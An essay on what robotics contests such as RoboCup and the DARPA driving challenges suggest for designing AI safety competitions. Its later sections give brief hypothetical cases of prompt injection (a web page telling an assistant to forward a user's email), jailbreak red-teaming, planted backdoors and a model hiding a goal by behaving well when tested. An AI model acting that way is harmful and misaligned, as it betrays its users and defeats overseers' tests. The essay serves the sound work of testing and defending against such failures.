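# What robotics grand challenges suggest about designing AI safety competitions

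## What robotics grand challenges and AI safety competitions are

A robotics grand challenge is a public contest with one hard, concrete goal that nobody has yet reached, such as sending a driverless vehicle across a desert or beating the human world champions at soccer with a team of robots. An AI safety competition is a contest, prize or public ranking that rewards people for finding, measuring or reducing the harm that AI can do. Robotics has run its contests since the early 1990s, and their organisers, entrants and critics have written about them at length. Designers of AI safety competitions face many of the same decisions, including which task to set, how to score it, what entrants may see beforehand and what happens to the winning work.

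### Contests, benchmarks and prizes

Most robotics contests are fixed-rule competitions, meaning that the organisers publish the task, the limits and the scoring before entrants build their systems. The first Amazon Picking Challenge, in 2015, was a small example. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports that a robot working without human help had 20 minutes to move twelve listed items from a warehouse shelf into a container. The items came from 25 products the organisers had chosen in advance. A correct pick earned 10 points if the item was alone in its bin, 15 if it shared the bin with one other item, and 20 if it shared it with two or more. Removing a wrong item lost the team 12 points, and damaging an item lost it 5. Every shelf layout offered 190 points. The winners scored 148, and about half of the 26 teams scored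 nothing.

The phrase "grand challenge" has looser uses outside robotics. In the White House's *21st Century Grand Challenges*, the Obama administration applied it to any ambitious but achievable goal that would help with a national or global problem and might catch the public's imagination. In RoboCup's *Objective*, a mission statement, the robot soccer federation keeps it for projects whose success would have a large effect on society. Robot soccer would not have that effect, so RoboCup classes it as a "landmark project", like the Apollo moon landings, where most of the value lies in the technology that people have to invent on the way. (RoboCup then calls its own goal a grand challenge anyway.)

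A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use repeatedly to compare systems. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual short definition of benchmarking as measuring a system's quality against an accepted standard. A benchmark doesn't require an event or a winner, but contests often produce one. *Academic Competitions* (Escalante and Kruchinina, 2023) describes how several machine-learning contests did this, including a series on automating the design of learning systems, whose tasks researchers still use widely.

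The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) describes an inducement prize as one meant to bring about a scientific or technical result that nobody has yet achieved. For example, in 1919 the businessman Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris, and Charles Lindbergh won it in 1927. A recognition prize, such as a Nobel, rewards past accomplishments, and its sponsor sets no particular goal in advance. Sponsors of both kinds pay after the work is finished. *Prize competitions*, from the US General Services Administration (GSA), contrasts prize competitions with grants and contracts, under which an agency picks one organisation and pays it as the work proceeds. Entrants in a prize competition bear their own costs, and only winners are paid.

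### Why robotics took up contests

In the 1980s, critics complained that AI researchers built grand theories on small results. Anderson, Baltes and Cheng (2011) largely accept this criticism in *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research*. They write that many ideas worked only on paper, and that the systems researchers did build ran in small, contrived environments. Researchers then used those results to persuade funders, the public and one another that much greater advances were close, and the cycle repeated.

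Towards the end of the decade, some researchers began to argue that an intelligent system has to be studied together with the surroundings in which it acts, including perception and timing. Cheaper microprocessors, memory and batteries allowed more laboratories to test this argument with mobile robots. But the old problem appeared in a new form with robots. Conference audiences mostly saw them on video, and whoever made the video could speed it up, stage it carefully, or show the one good run among many failures.

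In July 1992, AAAI, then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, held a robot competition in front of a live audience in San Jose. It wanted to bring some excitement back to its annual conference and to see what the robots could do outside the laboratory. In the first stage, the robots had to move around an arena full of obstacles and people while judges ran in front of them, shifted boxes and in some cases lay down in their path. Such a run is hard to fake because the organisers control the arena and outsiders choose the disturbances. A failed run is also hard to leave unreported because an audience has seen it.

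In *Robot Competitions* (2006), the roboticist Sven Behnke made a general case for using contests as benchmarks. Robotics papers typically reported results for one robot, on tasks its builders had chosen, in their own laboratory, so nobody could compare results between papers. He likened "proof by video" to proof by example, because a robot that works once on film may not work every time, or in slightly less controlled conditions. A contest gives every team the same task at a set time and place, outside its own laboratory. It also lets groups working on the same problem meet and exchange ideas. Soccer has a further advantage in his account, because goals provide an objective score and opponents improve every year, which makes the problem harder without any action by the organisers.

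Behnke also saw a weakness in how contests score whole systems. When one robot beats another, an observer often cannot tell whether the cause was better vision, better decisions or a faulty motor in the losing robot. He wanted contests to include separate tests of subsystems.

Anderson and colleagues add reasons of their own:

- A standard problem makes research more rigorous, because everyone's work faces the same measure.
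- The real world contains things that no designer anticipated, so brittle solutions break.
- A deadline forces teams to think about maintenance and adaptability as well as performance.
- Failure in public is visible, whereas researchers tend to leave failures out of their papers.
- A striking problem draws scientists, money and young people into the field.

They warn that the last of these can conflict with the others, because a good benchmark task may be dull to watch and the features that draw a crowd may contribute little to science.

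The people making this case had a stake in it. Behnke's university fielded a team at RoboCup in 2006, and Anderson and colleagues helped to run a contest for humanoid robots. They argue from experience and don't compare robotics with a field that did without contests. Behnke's one piece of data is that Team Osaka won the overall humanoid title at RoboCup for the third time in a row in 2006, which he takes as a sign that the contest measures performance objectively despite the luck in soccer. A repeat winner does suggest that the contest measures something stable, but that could be skill at robotics or skill at one league's version of soccer. More broadly, the Congressional Research Service found limited information on whether federal prize competitions spur innovation, although US agencies had run nearly 1,000 of them since 2010.

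Roboticists still argue for contests, but they now also describe the drawbacks. In *ManipulationNet*, a proposal for testing how robots handle objects, Chen, Kimble and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark should use the real world, provide assurance that entrants did the same task and reported it faithfully, and be open to many participants. Contests meet the first two requirements, whereas papers and videos give little assurance that anyone followed the protocol. But contests are expensive, exclude teams that cannot travel, and are hard to recreate afterward. Simulations are cheap and repeatable but get physical contact wrong. Memmesheimer and colleagues, who tested robots in a park, a pedestrian underpass and a public library, add that contests use structured, repeatable scenarios for fairness, and so fall short of the conditions a working robot meets. Serra, Azevedo and colleagues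 (2026), in *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions*, object that most contests give teams little reason to share what they build, so many teams build the same thing.

### The main robotics contests

The contests that supply most of the evidence are these:

- 1992: AAAI held its first robot competition, with 12 teams. The rules went out in 1991, the year Anderson and colleagues give for the start of the series.
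- 1996: Jong-Hwan Kim of KAIST, a Korean university, founded FIRA, which began with robot soccer and now uses several sports as test problems.
- 1997: RoboCup held its first official games, with over 40 teams. Its goal is a humanoid team that beats the World Cup winners by mid-century.
- 2004, 2005 and 2007: DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran two driverless races in the desert and one in a staged town; no vehicle finished the first, as DARPA (2014) recounts.
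- 2012–15: The DARPA Robotics Challenge set robots tasks from disaster response. Robohub's *DARPA's Robotics Challenge* (2015) puts the agency's investment at $96.6 million.
- 2015–17: Amazon's contests had robots pick goods from warehouse shelves and, by 2016, stow them as well, as Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues (2016), in *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016*, describe.
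- To 2021: The DARPA Subterranean Challenge ended in a Kentucky cavern, with one competition for physical robots and one for simulated robots, and $5 million in prizes according to DARPA (2021).
- 2024: The euROBIN contest in Nancy, France, brought together 15 robotic platforms and gave extra points to teams that used another team's software, hardware or data.

### Three kinds of AI safety competition

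A red-teaming contest rewards people for making an AI system break its safety rules, so that its developers can fix the weakness. For example, a company might train a chatbot to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, then open it to the public for a month and pay anyone who gets it to give the explanation. Robotics contests have no close equivalent, because their entrants build a machine rather than attack one supplied by the organiser.

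A safety prize is money for a research result, proposal or tool meant to make AI safer. For example, a foundation might offer $50,000 for the best written proposal on how to tell whether an AI system is reporting what it has actually found. A prize is an inducement if the foundation states the goal first, and a recognition if it looks back over the year's published work. Either way, a panel of judges usually has to choose the winner, because there is no finishing line as there is in a race.

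The third kind is a safety benchmark with a public ranking. For example, a benchmark might test detectors for backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has planted in a model to appear only when a particular trigger is present. Each team submits a detector, and the organiser runs it on a few hundred models, some with backdoors and some without. A web page ranks the teams by the share of models their detectors classified correctly.

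The case for contests is partly different for software. Entrants can send a detector to the organiser over the internet, and the organiser can run it a thousand times for little money, so the travel costs and unrepeatable conditions that concern Chen and colleagues matter much less. But there is also no crowd in the hall to guard against staged results. An organiser who wants the same protection has to get it in other ways, mainly by keeping the test material from entrants.

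### The score and the goal

In all these competitions, the organiser cannot directly score what it cares about, so it scores something else. DARPA wanted vehicles that could replace soldiers in dangerous work such as supply convoys, but in 2004 it measured whether a vehicle could finish a 142-mile desert course within ten hours. Amazon's contest was meant to advance warehouse automation in the long term, but the judges counted points for twelve items.

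A team then spends its limited time and people where the points are. The reason to hold a contest is to direct that effort. *Design of a Multi-Modal End-Effector and Grasping System* (Wade-McCue, Kelly-Boxall and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2017 Amazon winner combined a suction gripper with a two-sided one to handle the range of objects Amazon provided. Warehouses need robots that can handle varied objects, so in this respect the scoring rewarded useful work. It was less well matched to warehouse needs for books. Correll and colleagues report that several successful picks in 2015 lifted a soft-cover book by one cover and left the pages dangling. Those picks counted, though moving stock that way might damage it.

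Scores can diverge from a contest's goal in several ways. *Overfitting* means doing well on data already seen and worse on new data of the same kind, as when a program correctly labels every photograph in a published test but mislabels new photographs of the same objects. *Over-specialisation* means doing well under one contest's conditions and worse when those conditions change. Anderson and colleagues note that when RoboCup's rescue league replaced the flat floor of its simplest arena with angled panels, teams had a reason to prepare for exactly those panels instead of for rough ground in general. The Amazon contest unintentionally allowed similar specialisation. The same rubber duck sometimes arrived in a plastic bag and sometimes without one, which confused the robots' vision. The organisers let each team choose the version it preferred, although a working warehouse robot would have to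 handle both.

*Rule exploitation* means scoring well in ways that the rules allow but the organisers did not intend. As early as the first AAAI contests, winners had to explain that they had won by good science and not by loopholes or last-minute hacks. Contests were supposed to replace contrived laboratory settings, and Anderson and colleagues think that teams that tune a machine to one precise set of rules end up close to those settings again.

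*Transfer* is the use of a contest's methods, code, data or trained people outside the contest, and it is the best evidence that the score closely matched the goal. Sponsors can explicitly ask for transfer, as Napoleon's government did after offering 12,000 francs for a better way to preserve food. In 1809 it paid Nicolas Appert on condition that he publish his method, which became the basis of modern canning. Crediting a contest with transfer is harder when the work had other sources. In the ImageNet contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and neural-network designs that did well went on to shape computer vision. Escalante and Kruchinina describe the contest as a catalyst and testing ground for those advances, not their source.

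In AI safety the gap is wider, because the goal is usually to keep something from happening. Everyone can see when a vehicle fails to cross a desert, but a chatbot with a dangerous flaw that no entrant triggered looks the same as a chatbot without one. The number of successful attacks in a red-teaming contest therefore depends on who entered and how hard they tried, as well as on the chatbot. A backdoor detector's rank depends on which backdoors the organiser planted, and a real attacker may plant others. Judges of a safety prize may have to predict how well a method will work on AI systems that do not yet exist.

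## Deciding whether a competition suits the problem

A sponsor that wants a problem solved can hold a competition or pay a laboratory to work on it, and for many problems paying a laboratory is the better choice. In robotics, the case for competitions rests largely on the three driving challenges that DARPA ran between 2004 and 2007. No vehicle came close to finishing the first, and a commercial industry grew up after the last. It is harder to establish how much of this progress the challenges caused than the order of events suggests.

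### The three driving challenges

Throughout, the basic rule was that a vehicle had to drive itself over a set route against the clock, with nobody on board or steering by remote control. In the desert, a DARPA crew followed each vehicle and could start or stop it by radio.

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | Staged town with traffic |
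| Prizes | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Teams that applied | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Best result | About 7 miles | 6 hours 53 minutes | Just over 4 hours |

Carnegie Mellon University's Hummer, Sandstorm, went furthest in the 2004 race before taking a hairpin turn too fast. Another vehicle crashed into a fence, one went into reverse when it reached some sagebrush, and some never moved. DARPA announced the next day that it would hold a second race.

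In October 2005 Stanford University's Volkswagen, Stanley, won at an average of 19.1 miles per hour, about 11 minutes ahead of the first of two Carnegie Mellon vehicles. Four vehicles finished inside the ten-hour limit. A fifth, a truck called TerraMax, stopped in the desert overnight and finished the next day. The median vehicle went 26 miles, according to the distances DARPA (2006) reported to Congress. So the typical entrant had improved a great deal since 2004 but still could not cross the desert.

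The 2007 Urban Challenge put the vehicles in traffic on a disused air base in California. They had to merge, pass, park and handle intersections among one another and about 30 human-driven cars. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) describes 150 DARPA officials judging them with the state's driver handbook in hand. Carnegie Mellon's Chevrolet, Boss, came first, although a giant video screen interfered with its GPS and nearly kept it from starting. About half the vehicles were out by mid-morning. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* records two robots colliding and another, TerraMax, heading for a building.

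### Why five vehicles finished in 2005

DARPA judged that every vehicle in the 2005 race was mechanically able to finish, and that the event had largely been a software race. The Stanford team had treated it as one from the start, adding a motor to turn the steering column of a standard diesel SUV and putting most of its effort into the software.

DARPA also made crossing the desert easier for the software by supplying the route, so the software did not have to plan one. Two hours before the start, each team received a computer file of 2,935 points along the route, with speed limits and corridor widths. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) explain in *Stanley* that their software relied mostly on machine learning and on reasoning with probabilities. Thrun, who led the team, and his co-authors saw the race mainly as a test of finding the road and avoiding obstacles at speed.

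The driverless car Stanley worked out its position from GPS, motion sensors and wheel speeds. Five laser scanners on the roof measured the ground ahead, and the software used their readings to map which patches were drivable and choose a direction and speed. A camera extended the map beyond the ground that the lasers could confirm, so the car could safely drive faster. In Smithsonian magazine's *How a Blue SUV Named Stanley Revolutionized Driverless Car Technology*, the engineer Sven Strohband explains that the team drove the car by hand and recorded the laser data. The team then trained the vision system to look for distant ground that resembled the nearby ground the lasers had confirmed, without programming in a definition of a road.

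Several things had changed since 2004:

- *Time for testing.* Stanford had a crude version of the whole system running by December 2004, ten months before the race, and gave testing to a group separate from the developers.
- *New entrants.* Of the 195 teams that applied, 160 had not applied before, Stanford among them.
- *Better screening.* DARPA watched 136 videos, visited 118 teams to see their vehicles drive a 200-metre course, and ran 43 of them on a longer course with a tunnel that blocked GPS. It found that results at each stage predicted results in the race.

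Nobody can say how much each of these factors contributed. The second course was ten miles shorter and followed a different route, but that probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Stanford Magazine's *Drivers Not Wanted* reports that Stanley drove the entire 2004 course in July 2005, though with several incidents, any of which would have ended a real race. The developers then moved to the desert full time to find the faults. Carnegie Mellon's results are another check, because the same university went from 7 miles to two complete runs in 19 months.

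### What the military got for its money

DARPA told Congress that the 2005 event cost about $7.8 million on top of the $2 million prize. The money paid for things such as site visits, route surveys, wildlife monitoring, radio towers on four hilltops and 30 pickup trucks. More than 200 people worked on the final two weeks. The journalist Tweney, in *Eyes on the Prize*, reported a DARPA estimate of $22 million including the prize. The two figures may differ because they count different things. If the lower one is right, the prize was about a fifth of the total cost. The 2007 event had a total budget of about $30 million, according to New Equipment Digest (2017), compared with $3.5 million in prizes.

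Congress had asked DARPA for any plans to move the technology into military use, and DARPA's answer was modest. Oshkosh, the maker of TerraMax, had put its software and sensors into an unmanned version of an army cargo truck and demonstrated it in January 2006. Another company planned to sell a smaller version of the stabilised laser mount on one of Carnegie Mellon's vehicles. A team from Morgan Hill, California, was looking for military buyers for a rotating unit with 64 laser sensors. DARPA also listed as benefits publicity, new research proposals from people who had never worked with it, and applicants to engineering schools who mentioned the race. DARPA wrote this five months after the event, for the Congress that had authorised the prize, and most of the items it listed were plans.

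In 2000 Congress had also written into law a goal that a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, and DARPA gave that mandate as a reason for holding the races. The armed forces fell far short. In 2014, a year before the deadline, DARPA named two military efforts growing out of the challenges, both for the Marine Corps, and neither was a fleet in service. About a decade later a DARPA manager was still running a research programme on driving off-road without maps. The 2005 race had shown that a vehicle could cover a resupply route, but it did not test whether one could work around soldiers, in towns or under fire, as combat vehicles must.

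### From the contest to Google

The civilian effect was much larger. Google co-founder Larry Page flew in to watch the 2007 final. Two years later he asked Thrun to start a self-driving car project, and Thrun's first five hires had all taken part in the Urban Challenge, including Chris Urmson, who had led Carnegie Mellon's winning team. The project became Waymo, and other veterans founded or led Aurora, Argo AI and Zoox. Larry Burns, head of research at General Motors in 2007, recalled that car executives had expected the technology between 2030 and 2040. He credited Google's founders with bringing it forward by at least ten years, though he was consulting for Waymo when he said so.

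Contestants visibly moved into the industry, but the contest did not create their field. *Challenges as catalysts* (Hind, van der Vlist and Kanderske, 2024) traces the field to DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle of the 1980s, which covered about a kilometre in under 18 minutes in its first public demonstration. DARPA ended that project in 1988, amid complaints that public demonstrations had taken over from development. By then, Carnegie Mellon had begun its own series of vehicles, Navlab. Sebastian Thrun had held DARPA funding for more than eight years when he won the 2005 race with Stanford. The government had therefore long funded this kind of research by ordinary means at the two universities that dominated the races.

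The contests plausibly added a public test that outsiders found credible, a reason to build whole vehicles instead of parts, and a meeting place for people who later worked together. Thrun says efforts before 2005 had led nowhere. Michael Montemerlo, who wrote much of Stanley's software, says more cautiously that there had been plenty of research, much of it on automated highways. Google had money when the car industry was in crisis, but DARPA was not responsible for that. DARPA wrote in 2014 that the effects of the challenges were not easy to quantify.

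### What economists have measured

Measuring a prize's effect requires estimating what would have happened without it. Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, calls this the fundamental problem in evaluating prizes and says policymakers have very little evidence to draw on. Challenge Works (2026), which has run more than 100 prizes, still finds only a limited number of studies with a convincing comparison.

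The best of these studies, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011), uses the records of the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which tested new farm machinery at its annual show. Between 1839 and 1939 the society received 15,032 entries and made 1,986 awards. It announced a year ahead which kinds of machine it would reward, so the economists could test whether categories with more prizes drew more entrants and more patents. Doubling the prize money was associated with 7% more entrants, and each extra medal with 12% more.

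If a society offers prizes where inventors are already busy, the prizes can seem to work even when they do nothing. But from 1856 to 1872 the society rotated its prizes through three groups of machines on a fixed cycle, regardless of what inventors were working on. In those years an extra medal was associated with 8% more patents in its category, and doubling the cash with less than 1% more. Over the whole century, Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect on patents. In this draft they concluded that prizes drawing inventors away from other work could not explain the gain, but in the abstract of the published version, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), *Inducement prizes and innovation*, they acknowledge that it explains part of it.

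Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, found much less favourable results for a different body, the Royal Society of Arts. It offered nearly 6,000 premiums between 1754 and 1782 and paid out about a third of them. Its prizes went to areas that did not become important, and it eventually called its efforts futile. The likely reason is that it barred patented inventions, so anyone with a valuable idea took out a patent and ignored the prize. The agricultural society, by contrast, let winners have both a patent and a prize. Prizes seem to work better when they add to what good entrants can already earn than when they replace it.

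*Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) used observation, interviews and surveys to study a $10 million contest for cars that could exceed the equivalent of 100 miles per gallon. According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), 111 teams entered 136 vehicles and together spent far more than the prize money, and three teams each spent more than they could have won. Many teams said they wanted publicity, new markets or fun, and that winning was not a significant motive. The organisers had planned one race for one class of vehicle but ended up with two classes and two more races. Fiona Murray, who led the work, says sponsors wrongly think prizes run themselves for free.

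The study has no comparison group, so it describes what happened in a contest but cannot show whether the cars would have been developed without one. High spending by entrants is also ambiguous, because some of the money that promoters count as extra investment in the problem pays for a hundred teams to do the same work.

### When a company sets the task

DARPA, a public agency with no cars to sell, wrote the rules for its races. After Google's project began, much of the contest activity in self-driving moved to companies. Since 2020, Waymo has run yearly contests using recordings from its own vehicles. Hind, van der Vlist and Kanderske studied the first few through the published rules, data, rankings and technical reports. Entrants write programs for tasks such as drawing a box around every car and pedestrian in a scene. Waymo chooses the tasks, supplies the data, defines the score and changes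 all three from year to year.

Hind and colleagues argue that Waymo's contests fit outside researchers' work to the company's own schedule and tools. In 2021, for example, Waymo required programs to run in real time, and entrants in one contest had to report how fast their programs ran on a particular chip in Google's cloud. In 2022 it held a contest that barred laser data and used a new scoring formula suited to cameras. First prize was $15,000, well below the roughly $136,000 base salary of a Waymo software engineer. In 2023 first prize was up to $10,000 in credits for Google's cloud service.

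They also report small gains. In the main contest for detecting objects in three dimensions, the best score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.7711 in 2020 to 0.7764 in 2021 and 0.7914 in 2022. First place beat second by 0.0018 in 2022. The organisers of an earlier image-recognition contest had warned that the surest way to win was to improve slightly on last year's winner, so a new method that might eventually do better could lose before it matured.

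Hind and colleagues interviewed no entrants, so they cannot show what the entrants would otherwise have worked on. The data were also free, and many students could get no other recordings of that kind. Still, an AI safety competition would have the same arrangement if a company supplied the model under test, chose which harms count and wrote the scoring rule. Outside researchers would then work on the failures the company wanted found, and the company could leave out those that would embarrass it or delay a release.

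### Four conditions for a contest

The record of robotics grand challenges suggests that a competition suits a problem when an outsider can check whether an entry succeeded, many approaches are plausible, the goal is just beyond current capabilities, and entrants can afford to try.

Entries are easy to judge when there is little room for dispute about what counts as success, as with a prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Products are harder to judge. In 1992 a group of American electricity companies offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool met the technical specification, but most of the money depended on selling 250,000 refrigerators, and customers didn't want to pay the price. Williams presents this as a success for the sales test, because without it the sponsors would have paid for a machine that few people bought.

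Teams in a contest duplicate some of each other's work, so a contest makes more sense when there are many plausible approaches to try. If the sponsor already knows the right method and who is best at it, a contract costs less and wastes less effort. In 2004 nobody knew how to get a driverless car across a desert, so it made sense to let a hundred teams try different methods. The case for a contest is weaker in basic research, where the sponsor often cannot describe the desired result in advance.

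The distance between current technology and the goal is the hardest factor to judge beforehand. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a cheap test for two sexually transmitted infections. The test had to be 99% accurate, cost under 25 cents and suit health workers with a primary education. Nobody claimed the prize, and one analyst blames the number of requirements. If the goal is too close, the sponsor pays for something that was about to exist anyway. DARPA's 2004 goal was too far away in the sense that no vehicle finished the race, but the race showed everyone where the vehicles failed, and DARPA was prepared to try again.

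Stanford spent about $500,000 on Stanley before it won anything. Thrun said he could raise the money because the race was a rare and very large event, and that he could not have done so for a fifth or a twenty-fifth race. In 2007 the entrants ranged from universities and companies with millions of dollars to groups of five or six people converting their own cars. According to Make's *Cars Without Drivers* (2008), all the cars did respectably, but the richer teams' cars did better. DARPA had by then begun to pay some costs in advance, giving up to $1 million to each of 11 groups, according to The Future of Things' *DARPA's Urban Challenge 2007* (2007). Paying in advance lets more teams enter, but it also makes a contest more like the grants it was supposed to replace.

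### Three safety problems

*Resisting a known class of attack* meets the conditions fairly well. Consider an AI assistant that reads web pages for its user, and an attacker who hides instructions in a page telling it to forward the user's email. Entrants could submit defences, and the organiser could test each one on thousands of such pages and count how often the assistant forwards the email. Several approaches are plausible, including training the model to ignore such instructions, filtering pages before the model reads them, and requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends any email. The organiser can set the difficulty by choosing the attacks, and can keep entrants' costs down by supplying a model and computing time. It must also check that the assistant still does its job, because an assistant that refused to read web pages would otherwise get a perfect score. The main weakness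 is that the test covers only the attacks the organiser tried, so someone who studies the winning defence may soon find a way around it.

Detecting planted backdoors suits a competition best. The organiser planted them, so it knows which models have one and can mark every answer right or wrong. It can make the triggers rarer or subtler as detectors improve, much as DARPA moved its driving challenges from empty desert to traffic. Teams can also enter without spending much money. The organiser's backdoors would still differ from a real attacker's, perhaps greatly, because a real attacker would try much harder to hide them.

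*Showing that a model has no hidden aims* fails the first condition. Suppose a company wants proof that its model is not hiding a goal of its own by behaving well under observation. A model without such a goal would pass every behavioural test, but so might a model that has one and can recognise a test. Judges would therefore have no known answer against which to check an entry that declared the model clean.

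An organiser can replace this problem with one that does have an answer. It could train some models to pursue a secret goal, such as steering users towards a certain company's products, leave others alone, and ask entrants to identify which models have the goal and what it is. This would be a good contest, similar to the one for backdoors, but it would measure how well a method finds aims that someone put there on purpose. Applying the result to a model whose aims, if any, arose by accident in training would require showing that the two kinds of aim look alike inside the model, which the contest cannot do. Grants or prizes for open-ended research suit the original question better.

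### Proving a capability and ruling out failure

The difficulty with hidden aims is an extreme case of a difference that affects all three problems. The DARPA races tested whether something was possible, which a single success could prove. Stanley's desert crossing showed that a machine could do it, regardless of how many other vehicles had broken down or whether Stanley would have managed it again the next day.

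Safety depends on how often a system fails across all the times people use it. Suppose a car has a 0.5% chance, in each mile, of a fault that ends its run. Its chance of completing 132 miles is 0.995^132, or about 52%, so it could well win a $2 million prize. If a family drove it 12,000 miles a year, it would break down about 60 times. A contest with one run per entrant can hardly distinguish this car from one that is a hundred times more reliable, since both may finish. Even a long series of tests without a failure only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, which is an issue for how red-teaming contests are run.

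The driving teams' later history shows how wide the gap can be. Urmson was taking reporters for demonstration drives in Google's cars in 2010. In 2017 he was still working on the problem, and told New Equipment Digest that it is comparatively easy to build a system that mostly works and very hard to make it work all the time. Companies eventually put driverless cars into service in several American cities, but only after many years of development and road testing following the last race.

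Nobody in the desert races was trying to make the cars fail, either. An attacker looks for the one request in a million that gets past a model's safeguards, then repeats it and tells others. A failure rate measured on ordinary use, or on last year's attacks, can be far too low once people start to search for failures. Failures are rare under pressure only if they stay rare during such a search.

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, just as one finished race proves that a capability exists. A contest is therefore well suited to finding failures, and reasonably well suited to ranking defences or detectors on a common test. A developer that wants to claim that failures are rare has to keep testing after the event, against people who have seen the winning entry and are trying to beat it.

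## Setting the task and writing the rules

A contest's sponsor has to choose a task and write the scoring rules. Entrants then spend months or years on whatever the rules reward. RoboCup, the robot soccer competition, shows this effect well because it has revised its rules many times since 1997, and both organisers and entrants have written about the results.

### What robot soccer made researchers solve

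Five years before RoboCup had a league for humanoid robots, its founders set the goal of beating the human World Cup winners by 2050. Organisers can't use a goal that distant to score this year's work, but it helps them choose the next smaller task. Humanoids began by walking around a pole and taking penalty kicks, and in 2005 they played their first games of two against two. In 2026 they played the first match of eleven against eleven, between teams from Bremen and Leipzig, as Smith (2026) reports in *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*. But most matches that year had three robots a side, according to B-Human, the Bremen team.

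RoboCup also divided soccer into leagues, and each league fixed some parts of the problem so that teams could work on others. Behnke described them as they stood in 2006:

| League | What the rules fixed | What teams mostly worked on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Players existed only in software | Team play and learning |
| Small-size | Small wheeled robots, watched by cameras above the field | Drives, ball-handling devices and basic soccer skills |
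| Middle-size | Larger wheeled robots that carried their own sensors | The same, plus seeing the field from the robot |
| Four-legged | Every team used Sony's robot dog, the Aibo | Perception and control of 18 joint movements |
| Humanoid | Two legs, two arms and a head, with no outside power or computing | Building the robot, perception and control |

Programmers in the simulation league could work on passing and positioning without waiting for robots that could pass reliably. Behnke observed that the hardware leagues adopted this team play later, as their robots got better at moving and seeing.

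The rules also determined which problems teams could skip. For the robot dogs, the RoboCup Technical Committee's *RoboCup Four-Legged League Rule Book* (2007) specified a green carpet, white lines, one yellow goal, one sky-blue goal and a coloured post on each side of the halfway line, all under bright ceiling lights. A robot could use a large patch of yellow to identify which end it was facing. It didn't have to recognise a goal by its shape or cope with changes in daylight.

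Later rules removed this help. The RoboCup Technical Committee's *RoboCup Standard Platform League (NAO) Rule Book* (2024), the draft 2025 rules for the league's small-humanoid successor, made both goals white and put the fields near windows where possible. Identical goals make the field look the same from either end, so a robot has to keep track of which way it has been heading. Soccer fields are still easy to navigate, as Anderson and colleagues point out, because the lines and team colours are always there, while a robot searching a collapsed building has neither.

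Even a minor rule can change how teams design their software. The 2025 draft rules limited each team to 1,200 wireless messages between its robots per game, or about one a second. The committee said it would lower the limit later, to encourage teams to have their robots send messages only when something had happened. In 2026 a new league replaced the old one and allowed more messages, and B-Human changed its software to send them at regular intervals.

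### Broad tasks at AAAI

Some of the early AAAI contests set specific tasks, such as clearing up a tennis court. By 1997 the organisers were asking robots to serve hors d'oeuvres to guests and talk to them, and later to register for a conference and take part in it. No robot could complete these later tasks, so the organisers encouraged teams to demonstrate an approach to one part. Robots still couldn't complete them in 2011, when Anderson and colleagues looked back on the contests.

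That was good for exploration. Teams working on different pieces of a problem have more reason to take an interest in each other's work and less reason to look for small advantages in the rules. Anderson and colleagues, who attended, remember a relaxed and friendly event that was as much an exhibition as a contest.

But nobody could say who was ahead. A judge can admire both a robot that finds the registration desk and one that holds a conversation with the clerk, but has no common scale for comparing them. Stone (2003), in *Multiagent Competitions and Research*, adds that AAAI set some new tasks every year, which drew new entrants but left no way to measure year-to-year improvement on those tasks. Stone was comparing AAAI with RoboCup, where he had both won and organised events.

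### How teams exploited the rules

RoboCup's narrower tasks allowed comparison but also gave teams something precise to exploit. Anderson and colleagues, who helped run a rival contest, documented three cases.

The first concerns the small-size league. The team with more goals won, and the rules allowed robots to carry special devices for handling the ball. Teams built fast drives that could move in any direction, spinning bars that held the ball against the robot as it moved, and kickers that shot the ball so hard that the game looked and sounded more like pool. Some developed special rubber mixtures for faster acceleration. The league was supposed to test how well robots could perceive a game and play it together, but building a better kicker was an easier way to win than improving teamwork. Behnke counts ball-handling devices among the research topics of the wheeled leagues, but human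 players have no equivalent, so improving the devices does little to prepare robots for a match against humans.

In RoboCup's rescue league, robots search a mock disaster site for simulated victims. The 2005 rules multiplied a team's score for detecting the same victim with several kinds of sensor. A human operator could spot a victim through the robot's camera, then use its heat, motion and carbon dioxide sensors to report the same victim again. The contest was meant to measure how well a robot could search, but these extra points rewarded robots for carrying more sensors to a place the operator had already found. The additional readings did have some value, since warmth or breath can show that a person is alive.

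The third case concerned the field rather than the scoring. At RoboCup 1999, the small-size rules gave an exact width for the lines on the field. One team showed that the lines were 2 mm too wide and said that its vision system could not cope, so one of Anderson's co-authors had to repaint the centre lines at two in the morning. Because the rule was exact, the team could build a vision system that found lines of only one width, though the system was meant to find lines on a soccer field. The team could also cite the rule to complain when the painted lines didn't match it.

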